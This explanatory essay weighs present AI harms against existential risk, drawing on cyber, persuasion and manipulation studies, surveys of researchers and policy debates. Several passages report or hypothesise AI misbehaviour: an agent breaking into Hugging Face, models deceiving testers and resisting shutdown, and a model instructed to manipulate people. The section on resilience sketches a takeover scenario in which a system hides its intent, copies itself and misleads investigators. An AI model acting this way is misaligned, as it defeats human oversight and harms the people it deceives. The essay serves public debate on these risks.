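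The most careful review of the public evidence is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It separates finding a software flaw from exploiting it, because an attacker has to do both. On exploiting flaws, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. On one of the British institute's simulated networks, the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done even once. Some of the early scepticism arose because several comparisons had mistakenly used a weaker early version of the model.

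The review reaches a less certain conclusion about finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262 percent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 average, but some of the increase may reflect how hard people were looking, since Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Earlier models were also already good at finding flaws. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, which is heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned.

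These numbers are good evidence that attacks could get worse and that defenders can find far more flaws than before. They are poor evidence about how much damage AI-assisted hacking has done so far, because none of them is a count of victims. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that almost nobody knew how attackers use AI. Even so, testers can rerun a simulated attack on a new model or a repaired network, which gives hacking a large advantage over AI takeover as a problem to work on.

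### How good is the evidence on manipulation?

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Some participants talked to the company's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option, while a control group read cards slanted towards one option. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in some conversations and gave it only the goal in others.

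The model manipulated when told to, and the experiments changed what people believed and did. Results differed between countries and between subjects. Surprisingly, the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict success, so a company cannot measure the danger just by counting those tactics in transcripts.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion more generally and on a larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, testing 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Extra training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 percent. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less, contrary to a common fear. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

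AI can influence people's actions as well as their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults to talk to an AI model for about seven minutes. With some participants, the model argued for one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while a control group talked to an AI about a non-political topic. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

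The conditions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies at getting people to sign, although it still added 16.2 points. The conversations mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, but the signatures they gained came mainly from existing supporters. A campaign using AI might therefore do more by mobilising sympathisers than by converting opponents, and studies that measure only opinions would miss that effect.

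AI also persuades people more effectively than professionals do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. AI kept its advantage even after the experts had practised against it with a coaching tool. In the last study it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

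These are large, well-designed experiments, but signing a petition or giving to a children's charity harms nobody, and the petition study paid participants for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that it may be hard to keep people engaged for that long outside a paid survey. The studies show that AI can change what people do once it has their attention, but not that anyone has used this to do great damage. They are all compatible with Bales's judgement that disinformation had so far had little effect on elections.

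### Justice

The argument from justice is based on what people owe one another. AI systems are already injuring identifiable people. Someone wronged by a company or government has a claim to protection and redress, and benefits to other people do not cancel that claim, no matter how many people benefit. The injured therefore have the first claim on attention and money.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions. They accept that future people matter, but object to expected-value calculations in which a small chance of extinction outweighs any present wrong. In their view, dignity cannot be added up, and if harms are multiplied by the number of future lives, today's victims will always have to wait. They also regard expert estimates of the chance of disaster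 as personal judgements presented as data.

The most prominent claims of injury are now in court. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on October 14. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. The complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users. These are allegations, and causation will be hard to prove when the person was already in distress. Narayanan and Kapoor note that researchers still disagree about how much harm social media did, whereas investigators can usually trace a car crash to a faulty part. Chatbot cases probably fall between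 the two, because there is a log of the conversation.

But extinction would have identifiable victims too. If AI kills everyone in 2040, the dead will include most of the teenagers these lawsuits are meant to protect. It doesn't matter that nobody can name the victims in advance, since fire codes also protect people nobody can name in advance. And a company that knowingly risks everyone's life arguably wrongs people today, even if no disaster has happened yet.

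Defenders of the argument can reply that only an injured person can claim compensation and an account of what happened from the company responsible. Someone who faces a small and disputed chance of injury can ask only for caution. The reply is convincing about what a developer owes a bereaved family, and it explains why telling victims to wait causes such offence. It gives less guidance to a researcher or donor who has injured nobody and is choosing which future harm to prevent.

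### Tractability

A person who is moved by neither the evidence nor the victims may still prefer to work where success is likely. The premises are these:

1. Effort does the most good where people know what to do.
2. For most mundane harms they do know, because existing institutions and tools can deal with them.
3. Nobody yet knows how to keep control of an AI system far more capable than people.

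Put together, they favour spending the next hour or dollar on mundane harms.

Phishing illustrates the second premise. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a thief, so training it to refuse will either block honest work or fail to stop the crime. The better defences work after the email is written: filters that scan incoming mail, browsers that block malicious sites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and staff who know what to look for. Security engineers have spent decades building these against human criminals. Regulators have tools as well. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the decline of Cruise, a self-driving car company with a poor safety record, to the loss of its licence.

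Research on AI safety is already more practical than its reputation suggests. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers published up to November 2023. About two thirds proposed or tested a concrete remedy, and very few dealt explicitly with extinction. The sample probably underrepresents work on extinction, since the AI safety community has often published on its own forums instead of in journals.

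Extra help from the AI safety community might do little to improve cyber defense. Banks and software companies lose money when criminals break in, so they have every reason to buy good defensive tools themselves. Palo Alto Networks, a security firm in Project Glasswing, said that the newest models did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, and it did not need charitable funding for that work.

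The reply is that many targets are poor. A small hospital or a town's water company faces the same attackers as a bank, without the bank's security staff. Families cannot commission research on what chatbots do to their children. So tractability is a much stronger reason to help those whom the market neglects than to work on mundane harms in general. Some mundane harms are also not tractable. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulators were slow to act on social media and that market forces did not correct its harms.

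### Robustness: resilience as a strategy

The argument from robustness accepts that nobody knows how powerful AI will become:

1. Experts disagree about whether superintelligence is coming, and they will probably not agree in time to guide policy.
2. In that situation governments should prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, whoever turns out to be right.
3. Resilience, a society's capacity to absorb, resist and recover from shocks, helps whether the shock comes from a criminal, an accident or a misaligned AI system.
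4. Drastic measures against superintelligence help only if superintelligence is coming, and do damage if it isn't.

Governments should therefore build their policy around resilience.

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, is the fullest statement of this view. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform society. They distinguish inventing new methods from building useful products, and both from the slow process of people changing how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for almost 40 years, until they redesigned whole factories around it. Safety concerns slow adoption further. For example, one company's tool for detecting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which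 would not be known in time.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can stay in control without solving alignment. In the takeover scenario, safety depends on giving a powerful system the right goals. They would instead keep capable systems from gaining power, using audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs, and the security rule that a program should have access only to what its task requires.

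They sort resilience measures into four groups.

| Kind of measure | Examples | If superintelligence comes |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the foundations of democracy | A free press, fair labour markets | Helps |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government, international cooperation | Helps |
| Defending against known dangers | Early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, AI tools for defenders | Helps |
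| Spreading AI and its oversight widely | Open models, more competition, several regulators instead of one | May make it harder to control |

The opposite approach, which Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation, limits who can have powerful AI. Governments might restrict chip exports, require a licence to build advanced models, or forbid companies to release models for anyone to download. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would fail and leave everyone less safe. The knowledge needed to build these models is already widespread and costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly harsh. If a few companies supplied all AI, a flaw in one model would expose everyone who relied on it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread in the 2000s. Defenders would lose tools that determined attackers could build for themselves. Only employees of a few companies could study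 the most advanced systems closely. And a society that had relied on keeping AI scarce would be unprepared if someone leaked or stole a model.

Their last point is that some safety measures that keep control with the developer paradoxically give an AI system more of the access or autonomy it would need to escape control. These measures give the system more information about its users, or let it make more decisions itself, so that it can judge which requests are dangerous.

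Resilience may fail in the case that worries people most, an adversary that out-plans every human institution. Better email filters and stockpiles of masks would probably not stop it. If so, the third premise holds only for shocks up to a certain size. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that hardened infrastructure protects against misaligned systems as well as criminals. They have a point about early or clumsy systems, which would need to break into computers, obtain money or deceive people, all of which are harder in a well-defended society. But they can only hope that the same defenses would work against a far more capable system.

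Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to pursue the fourth group of measures cautiously and be ready to change course. But governments that encourage open models cannot reverse that choice, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This makes the policy hard to justify in the name of robustness.

### Assumptions that 2026 has put under strain

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential work, and named the speed of adoption as a figure to watch. Project Glasswing complicates their view, because within two months large organisations were using a new model to secure important software and were recording flaws at several times the usual rate. Software may be special, since an engineer can test a suspected flaw almost at once, far faster than a hospital can test a new treatment. But slow adoption elsewhere now also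 carries a risk, because an attacker can start using a new model the day it appears, and a hospital that takes years to replace its computers will be exposed for all that time.

They also expected AI to favour defenders, because defenders can search their own systems and repair flaws first. Epoch AI found the clearest improvement in exploiting flaws, which is the attacker's task. This skill also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves them hours on false alarms. But Epoch AI expects that if such models became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks, so whether attackers or defenders gain may depend on how quickly people install updates.

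Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The experiments with debaters and canvassers do not refute this prediction, because people give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out about an earlier study. But the experiments do undermine the reasoning behind the prediction, which was that human persuaders were already close to the limit of what is possible and that speed rarely matters. AI won largely by supplying more information faster, and trained experts could match it only when it had to write at human speed and length.

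A fourth assumption was that systems that misread their instructions would fail early tests and never be used for important work. The agent incidents in the previous section count against this, since Anthropic's tests had given no warning of them.

Their doubts about nonproliferation have held up better. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep these capabilities out of the wrong hands. Yet Glasswing shows that scarcity can support resilience when it is temporary and defenders use the time. Anthropic restricted a model so that defenders could use it first, and even a few months of scarcity gave them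 time to make repairs.

### The OpenAI Foundation's programme

AI resilience now has a very rich backer in the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that OpenAI set apart when it restructured in 2025. In March, Taylor (2026) announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on disease research, jobs, AI resilience and community projects. This was the start of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the resilience programme.

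Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, explains that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, which Zaremba now calls "only one part of the puzzle." The programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants when Zaremba wrote. It has four areas:

- Biological defence. The foundation favours measures that work against any pathogen, including ones nobody has seen before. It wants to make dangerous materials and expertise harder to obtain, detect outbreaks earlier, and improve protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical treatments.
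- Cyber defence. Large companies can pay for their own security, so the money is meant for important organisations that cannot. The foundation is also preparing for new security problems that much more capable AI would bring.
- Model safety. This covers independent bodies that evaluate models, public infrastructure for checking that companies deploy them safely, and research on alignment. Zaremba writes openly of models that might break out, deceive people or pursue goals of their own.
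- Young people. The first step is independent research on how AI affects learning, development and relationships, which could then inform product standards and the decisions of schools and families.

The list includes both kinds of concern. Work on young people addresses a mundane harm, model safety is partly about loss of control, and an engineered pandemic could be anything from a local tragedy to an existential catastrophe.

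OpenAI stands to gain if this approach catches on. Resilience means that hospitals, schools and governments adapt to powerful AI, while a pause or a licensing system would slow OpenAI down. The foundation has the same interest, because nearly everything it can ever give away depends on OpenAI's success. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times, reports that at the end of 2025 the foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares. The company can also win customers this way. In September it committed $1 billion to cyber defence for essential services, including help in the form of its own AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The commitment was also good publicity, as the company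 was under scrutiny at the time because its agent had broken into Hugging Face.

Motive alone doesn't settle the matter here, just as it doesn't when critics question the motives of executives who warn of extinction. Zaremba's historical examples are more informative. Societies made fire and electricity safe with hydrants and fire departments, but also with building codes, insulated wiring and independent testing, which constrained the people who put up buildings and sold equipment. A foundation cannot impose such rules, but it can pay for research that would support them. The test of its independence is whether it funds evaluators who publish findings that hurt OpenAI, or research that supports rules OpenAI would dislike.

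There are some signs in its favour. The OpenAI Foundation has added Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, to its board. It has also approved $1 billion in grants across all its programmes in eight months, after $41 million in the whole of 2025, according to TMTPost's Chinese-language report on the foundation's assets (2026). The $1 billion is still less than one percent of its assets, most of which it cannot quickly turn into cash.

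### Learning

The argument from learning is that people can use today's AI failures to learn how to prevent larger ones. Engineers in other fields made dangerous technology safer by studying accidents. Small AI failures have some of the same causes as large ones would, and the laws, inspectors and reporting systems that people build for small failures will be in place when larger ones come. Dealing with mundane harms is therefore the best available preparation for existential risk, even for people who care only about that risk.

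Kasirzadeh draws on aviation, where early aircraft inspections grew over decades into today's strict rules. Kasirzadeh's proposals include an AI version of aviation's confidential database of near misses, and expert bodies to audit models and check developers' claims. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the 2010 "flash crash", to which automated trading probably contributed. Regulators afterward introduced new automatic trading halts. Loi and colleagues describe the opposite path, in which governments let human rights violations go unchecked, democracy weakens, and countries lose the ability to act together and so can no longer deal with an existential threat. They admit that this sequence needs empirical research.

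People can learn from a failure only if they survive it. Aviation could learn from its crashes because each one killed a limited number of people and left wreckage to examine, but an AI takeover would leave nobody to hold an inquiry. People might also draw the wrong lessons from small failures. An AI system that behaved well until it was strong enough to resist correction would produce no minor incidents of the relevant kind, so people would grow more confident as the danger increased. Some of the law would not help either, because lawsuits deter a company by making it pay afterwards, and nobody would be left to sue.

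Kasirzadeh grants that AI presents "fundamentally different challenges" but expects standards to develop in the same gradual way. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem, since testers already look for it and can examine a model's internal workings, which no one can do with a human liar. The agent incidents give this some support, since the failures were visible, did little damage, and could be studied and reported by Anthropic. A near-miss database could make such reporting routine. But pilots report near misses partly because the system protects them when they do, while an AI company that describes its model's worst behaviour currently gives regulators, rivals and plaintiffs material to use against it.

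## The case for keeping existential risk first, and the complaint that it is dismissed

Nobody can learn from a disaster that kills everyone, and people who put existential risk first build their case on this. They reason as follows:

1. Human extinction would be a total and permanent loss.
2. The chance that AI causes it is too high to neglect.
3. Some work lowers that chance.
4. Few people do this work, so each extra person or dollar makes an unusually large difference.
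5. Nobody could recover afterwards, so the work has to come beforehand.

Therefore an hour or a dollar spent on existential risk does more good, on average, than one spent on fraud, bias or hacking.

Few people dispute that extinction would be total and permanent. A country that spends too little on cyber defence can see the damage and spend more next year, but no one could make that kind of correction after extinction. Some researchers also think there is little time left to prevent it. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported in September that Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." The other premises of the case for putting existential risk first are much more controversial.

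### How likely is extinction?

Individual estimates range from nearly 0 to nearly 100 percent. Grey and Segerie list Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, at below 0.01 percent, Hinton at 10 to 20 percent, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 percent. These people are often answering different questions. Some mean extinction and others include permanent disempowerment, and they assume different dates and policies. For example, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

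Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the complaint that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling." It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Many of the worried researchers agree about current systems, and their estimates are forecasts about systems that nobody has built yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, called the risk from present models low but put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to Common Dreams.

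*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pooled the judgments of 272 experts. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks a greater than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. But a catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A million deaths would be one person in 8,000, and a very large cyberattack might cost $100 billion without killing anyone. The study is a good reason to take AI risk seriously in general, but it provides little evidence about extinction.

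### What AI researchers believe

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents, mostly academics. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that over half of them saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Seventy-two percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

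The 2023 survey gave its 2,778 respondents differently worded questions. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The 2024 figure of "over half" is around the top of that range, so either concern had grown slightly or Alexander quoted the wording that drew the most worried answers. On one of the 2023 questions, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was higher because some people gave very high numbers.

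Critics think the survey encourages alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take it after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If enough people declined for that reason, the results would overstate the field's concern.

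Grace answers such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people can have quit in protest. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, so activists were not responsible for the result. This is a convincing defence against the charge of bias, but it also means that many of the estimates came from people who had hardly considered the subject.

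Only 15 percent of the people Grace contacted in 2023 took part, and self-selection can have a very large effect. People who came to a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk answered nearly the same question, and their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may attract those most optimistic about the field, which might bias results in the other direction.

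*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports another large survey, which invited almost 100,000 researchers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Only 3 percent named existential risk when asked what one thing about AI worried them most, which seems at first to contradict Grace's survey. About 11 percent named malicious use, 9 percent misinformation and 7 percent jobs. Another 4 percent named alignment and control, which partly overlaps with existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology. They also object that Grace's survey treats researchers as if they could predict the future.

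The two results are compatible. Someone can believe that extinction has a 5 percent chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. A question about people's greatest worry therefore doesn't measure how many of them think extinction is a real possibility. In Grace's 2023 survey, more than half of respondents thought misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern. The samples also differ, because O'Donovan and colleagues included social scientists and people who apply AI in other fields. Their reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the responses they analysed came from about 4 percent of the people they invited.

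Together the surveys show that more than a few AI researchers take extinction seriously, but that a minority put it first. They can't establish that the true probability is near 5 percent, and Grace advises treating the answers as rough estimates. The answers are also two years old. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, though people can want that for many reasons.

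### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donor must choose between two programmes that cost the same. Programme A protects hospitals from hackers and saves 500 lives for certain. Programme B funds research that cuts the chance of human extinction by one in a million, for example from 5 percent to 4.9999 percent.

With about 8 billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. Programme B therefore saves 16 times as many lives as programme A, which saves 500. The two programmes are equally good if B cuts the chance of extinction by 6.25 in 100 million, which is 500 divided by 8 billion. If B cuts it by less than that, A is better.

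| Cut in the chance of extinction | Whose lives count | Expected lives saved by B | Better programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | People alive now | 8,000 | B |
| 6.25 in 100 million | People alive now | 500 | Equal |
| 1 in 100 million | People alive now | 80 | A |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 generations of 8 billion | 8,000 | B |

Nobody can check directly which row is right, because no experiment can distinguish a 5 percent chance of extinction from a 4.9999 percent chance, and if humanity survives, both figures will seem equally reasonable. By contrast, investigators could estimate how many patients programme A saved by comparing protected hospitals with unprotected ones. Two donors could share the same values, agree on every observable fact, and still choose different programmes because one guessed a number 20 times smaller.

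To favour programme A, a sceptic has to doubt that programme B's research does any good, as well as doubting that extinction is likely. Even if the risk is only 0.01 percent, the upper limit of LeCun's estimate, programme B is still the better choice if it removes more than one part in 1,600 of that risk.

Programme B might also backfire, for example if safety research makes AI more useful and so speeds up a race to build it. This concern is part of the argument over Anthropic. Suppose programme B either cuts the risk by one in a million or raises it by the same amount. It then beats programme A only if the chance that it helps is greater than about 53 percent. It would be hard to be sure the chance is that high in a young field where insiders disagree about whether their largest projects have helped.

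If the next 100 generations count as much as people alive now, the probability at which the two programmes are equal falls to 6.25 in 10 billion. Some philosophers reject this step because they think preventing a death matters far more than making it possible for someone to be born, since a person who never exists loses nothing. With enough future generations, a one-in-a-trillion guess would also outweigh any number of patients, which many people take as a reason to distrust the method. Loi and colleagues objected to it on similar grounds. But donors can choose programme B without counting future people, as the first row of the table shows.

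The calculation counts only deaths, so it leaves out a permanent dictatorship, which might kill comparatively few people. It also assumes that programme A has no effect on extinction. If Kasirzadeh is right that many smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe, protecting hospitals might reduce existential risk slightly. Reducing that risk by one in 10 million would be worth another 800 lives, which would more than double programme A's value but still leave it well below programme B's.

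### Does the work help, and who else would do it?

How much research can reduce the risk matters at least as much as how large the risk is. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), of the AI company Mechanize, argue that the case for doom can't be tested. They complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text to respond to. If the case can't be tested, no observation could show that research was reducing the danger.

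Parts of the case are testable, however. If the AI safety community is right, capable models should sometimes deceive the people testing them and resist being switched off. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), an opinion poll on AI policy, lists among the arguments for regulation that leading models already do both in controlled tests. Researchers can also measure whether a change in training reduces such behaviour, as Anthropic did when it compared Mythos 5 with newer models. This is evidence that the work can improve current systems. It is still unknown whether the same methods will work on a system that understands the tests better than its testers do.

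The premise that few people do the work was more obviously true ten years ago. Open Philanthropy has spent an average of roughly $50 million a year since 2016, and the OpenAI Foundation now funds some of this work too. AI companies also have commercial reasons to fund some safety research, since customers do not want a model that breaks into other companies' computers. As with cyber defence, extra money does the most good where companies have little reason to spend their own, such as on outside evaluators who can criticise them or on dangers that will appear only in much more capable systems.

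### Why resilience might fail against a stronger opponent

Resilience usually works because people notice that something has gone wrong, limit the damage, and make repairs before the next shock. Many in the AI safety community doubt that this would work against an AI system more capable than the people defending against it. The system could behave well until it was ready to act, so people would see no warning signs. It could search thousands of hospitals, banks and water companies for the weakest one, while defenders had to protect them all. It could also hinder repairs by misleading investigators or leaving copies of itself on other computers.

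AIPI's summary adds that failures people can manage today would become intolerable in systems that run critical infrastructure, weapons or their own further development. Self-improvement worries people most because defences might be out of date before they were finished. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes an October event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where self-improving AI seemed the most urgent development to address.

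A weak chess player facing a champion can predict losing without knowing which move will lose the game. Many people in the AI safety community think about superintelligence in roughly this way, so they are unimpressed when someone asks exactly how AI would kill everyone. But chess players start with equal pieces, and a weak player with enough extra pieces can beat a champion. Humans would start with nearly all the computers, money, factories and soldiers.

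People defending against a rogue system would also have thousands of AI systems of their own, many of them nearly as capable, which could search for flaws and watch for intruders around the clock. Project Glasswing was a small example of defenders getting the best tools first. This reply is strong if capabilities grow gradually and many organisations have similar systems.

The argument that defenders can use AI to stop an attacking AI becomes much weaker if one system is far ahead of the rest. The most capable model exists inside one company before anyone outside can use it, so for a time outside defenders have nothing as capable. The defenders' AI might also share the attacker's faults, because both could come from the same developer and similar training. And some defences are slow to put in place, however well designed. AI might design a vaccine within days, but people would still have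 to test it, manufacture billions of doses and deliver them.

Defending with AI therefore requires at least some AI systems that people can trust. A society that relied on misaligned AI systems for defense could be worse off than one with no AI defenses, because it would have given those systems access to everything they were supposed to protect. Resilience can give researchers more time to work on alignment, but it can't fully replace that work.

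### Four things people call dismissal

The AI safety community often complains that others dismiss existential risk. People use "dismiss" to mean arguing that the risk is negligible, calling it science fiction, calling it a corporate plot, or leaving it out for tactical reasons.

Denying the risk is ordinary disagreement if the person gives reasons. Barnett and colleagues, for example, object that the predictions are untestable, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep capable systems from gaining power. They may be wrong, but calling their arguments dismissive is unfair and discourages people from answering them.

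Müller and Bostrom (2016) noted in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that some people already ignored the dangers of superintelligence or considered them science fiction. Greenwood (2026) makes a similar charge in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, with a humorous parable about a government that ignores aviation safety experts and pays eccentric bloggers to study the danger of superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The parable makes a fair point about which experts get money and attention, but it fails as an argument about the danger because nobody is spending billions of dollars to create such dogs, whereas several companies are openly trying to build superhuman AI.

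In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in copyright cases against AI companies, calls such scenarios the "Skynet fallacy," after the hostile computer in the Terminator films. He complains that they frighten people without suggesting realistic policy changes. Yet he accepts that AI could plausibly hack its way out of its container, and says that this is already happening, so even on his account such scenarios can be partly true.

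Some academics avoid the subject out of professional caution rather than contempt. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, written by an academic AI researcher, explains that the field lost credibility in the "AI winters," when its grand promises failed, and researchers learned to value rigorous results over predictions. That habit made sense for a long time, but the paper argues that AI can now do so much that the subject requires little speculation. It also describes colleagues who expect AI to surpass people at every mental task soon but still live as they did before.

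People who avoid mentioning existential risk for tactical reasons may be just as worried as those who talk about it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that executives and senior researchers often "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible." *What just happened?* accuses parts of the AI safety community of a related silence, saying that people who wanted influence over how AI developed were slow to criticise AI companies that misused safety arguments. Officials who would ignore talk of extinction may listen to more moderate language, but such language also gives the public a false idea of what insiders believe. People who later discover the difference may reasonably wonder what else insiders have kept from them.

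### The corporate-plot dispute

The plot theory spread in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, and it appeals to people on both left and right. LaChance (2026), in *Mollie Hemingway*, reports the conservative commentator Mollie Hemingway's view that the people behind the "AI hysteria" want "control for a post-Trump environment" so they can censor others and keep out competitors. Alexander, who has long taken AI risk seriously, sorts such theories into three versions. Two repeat complaints from 2023 that the companies are hyping their products or distracting people from mundane harms. In the most popular version, the companies want regulatory capture, meaning rules that let a few large companies build AI and shut everyone else out.

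Alexander calls all three versions clearly false. Part of the evidence is that experts outside the companies are just as worried, as the 2024 survey suggests. Hinton quit Google in 2023 to warn people about AI, and Bengio turned to activism the same year. Others risked money to speak, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company.

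A list of names can't show that outsiders are "just as" worried, since a critic could list outsiders who aren't. The surveys are better evidence. In 2023 Grace compared industry and university researchers, and the median estimate in both groups was at least 5 percent. Concern also extends beyond AI researchers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) found that most of the national security professionals it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute supported that survey, so it wasn't entirely independent of the AI safety community.

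Alexander also argues that company leaders held these beliefs before they had anything to gain from them. In October 2013, Dario Amodei took part in a long debate about AI risk with Yudkowsky and others, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he did not work in technology. In a 2017 podcast interview, while employed at OpenAI, he said that companies might race to build powerful AI and neglect safety, and he hoped that they could learn to cooperate. Page Hedley, an adviser whom Amodei hired, proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid a "catastrophic" race. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how to raise more money, so he apparently did not see talk of catastrophe as a business strategy.

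Alexander's last argument is that such plots would be incredibly dumb. This is persuasive against the distraction version, because a company worried about copyright lawsuits would be foolish to change the subject to whether governments should shut it down. It is less persuasive against regulatory capture, because a company might accept strict rules if it could afford to follow them and its smaller rivals couldn't.

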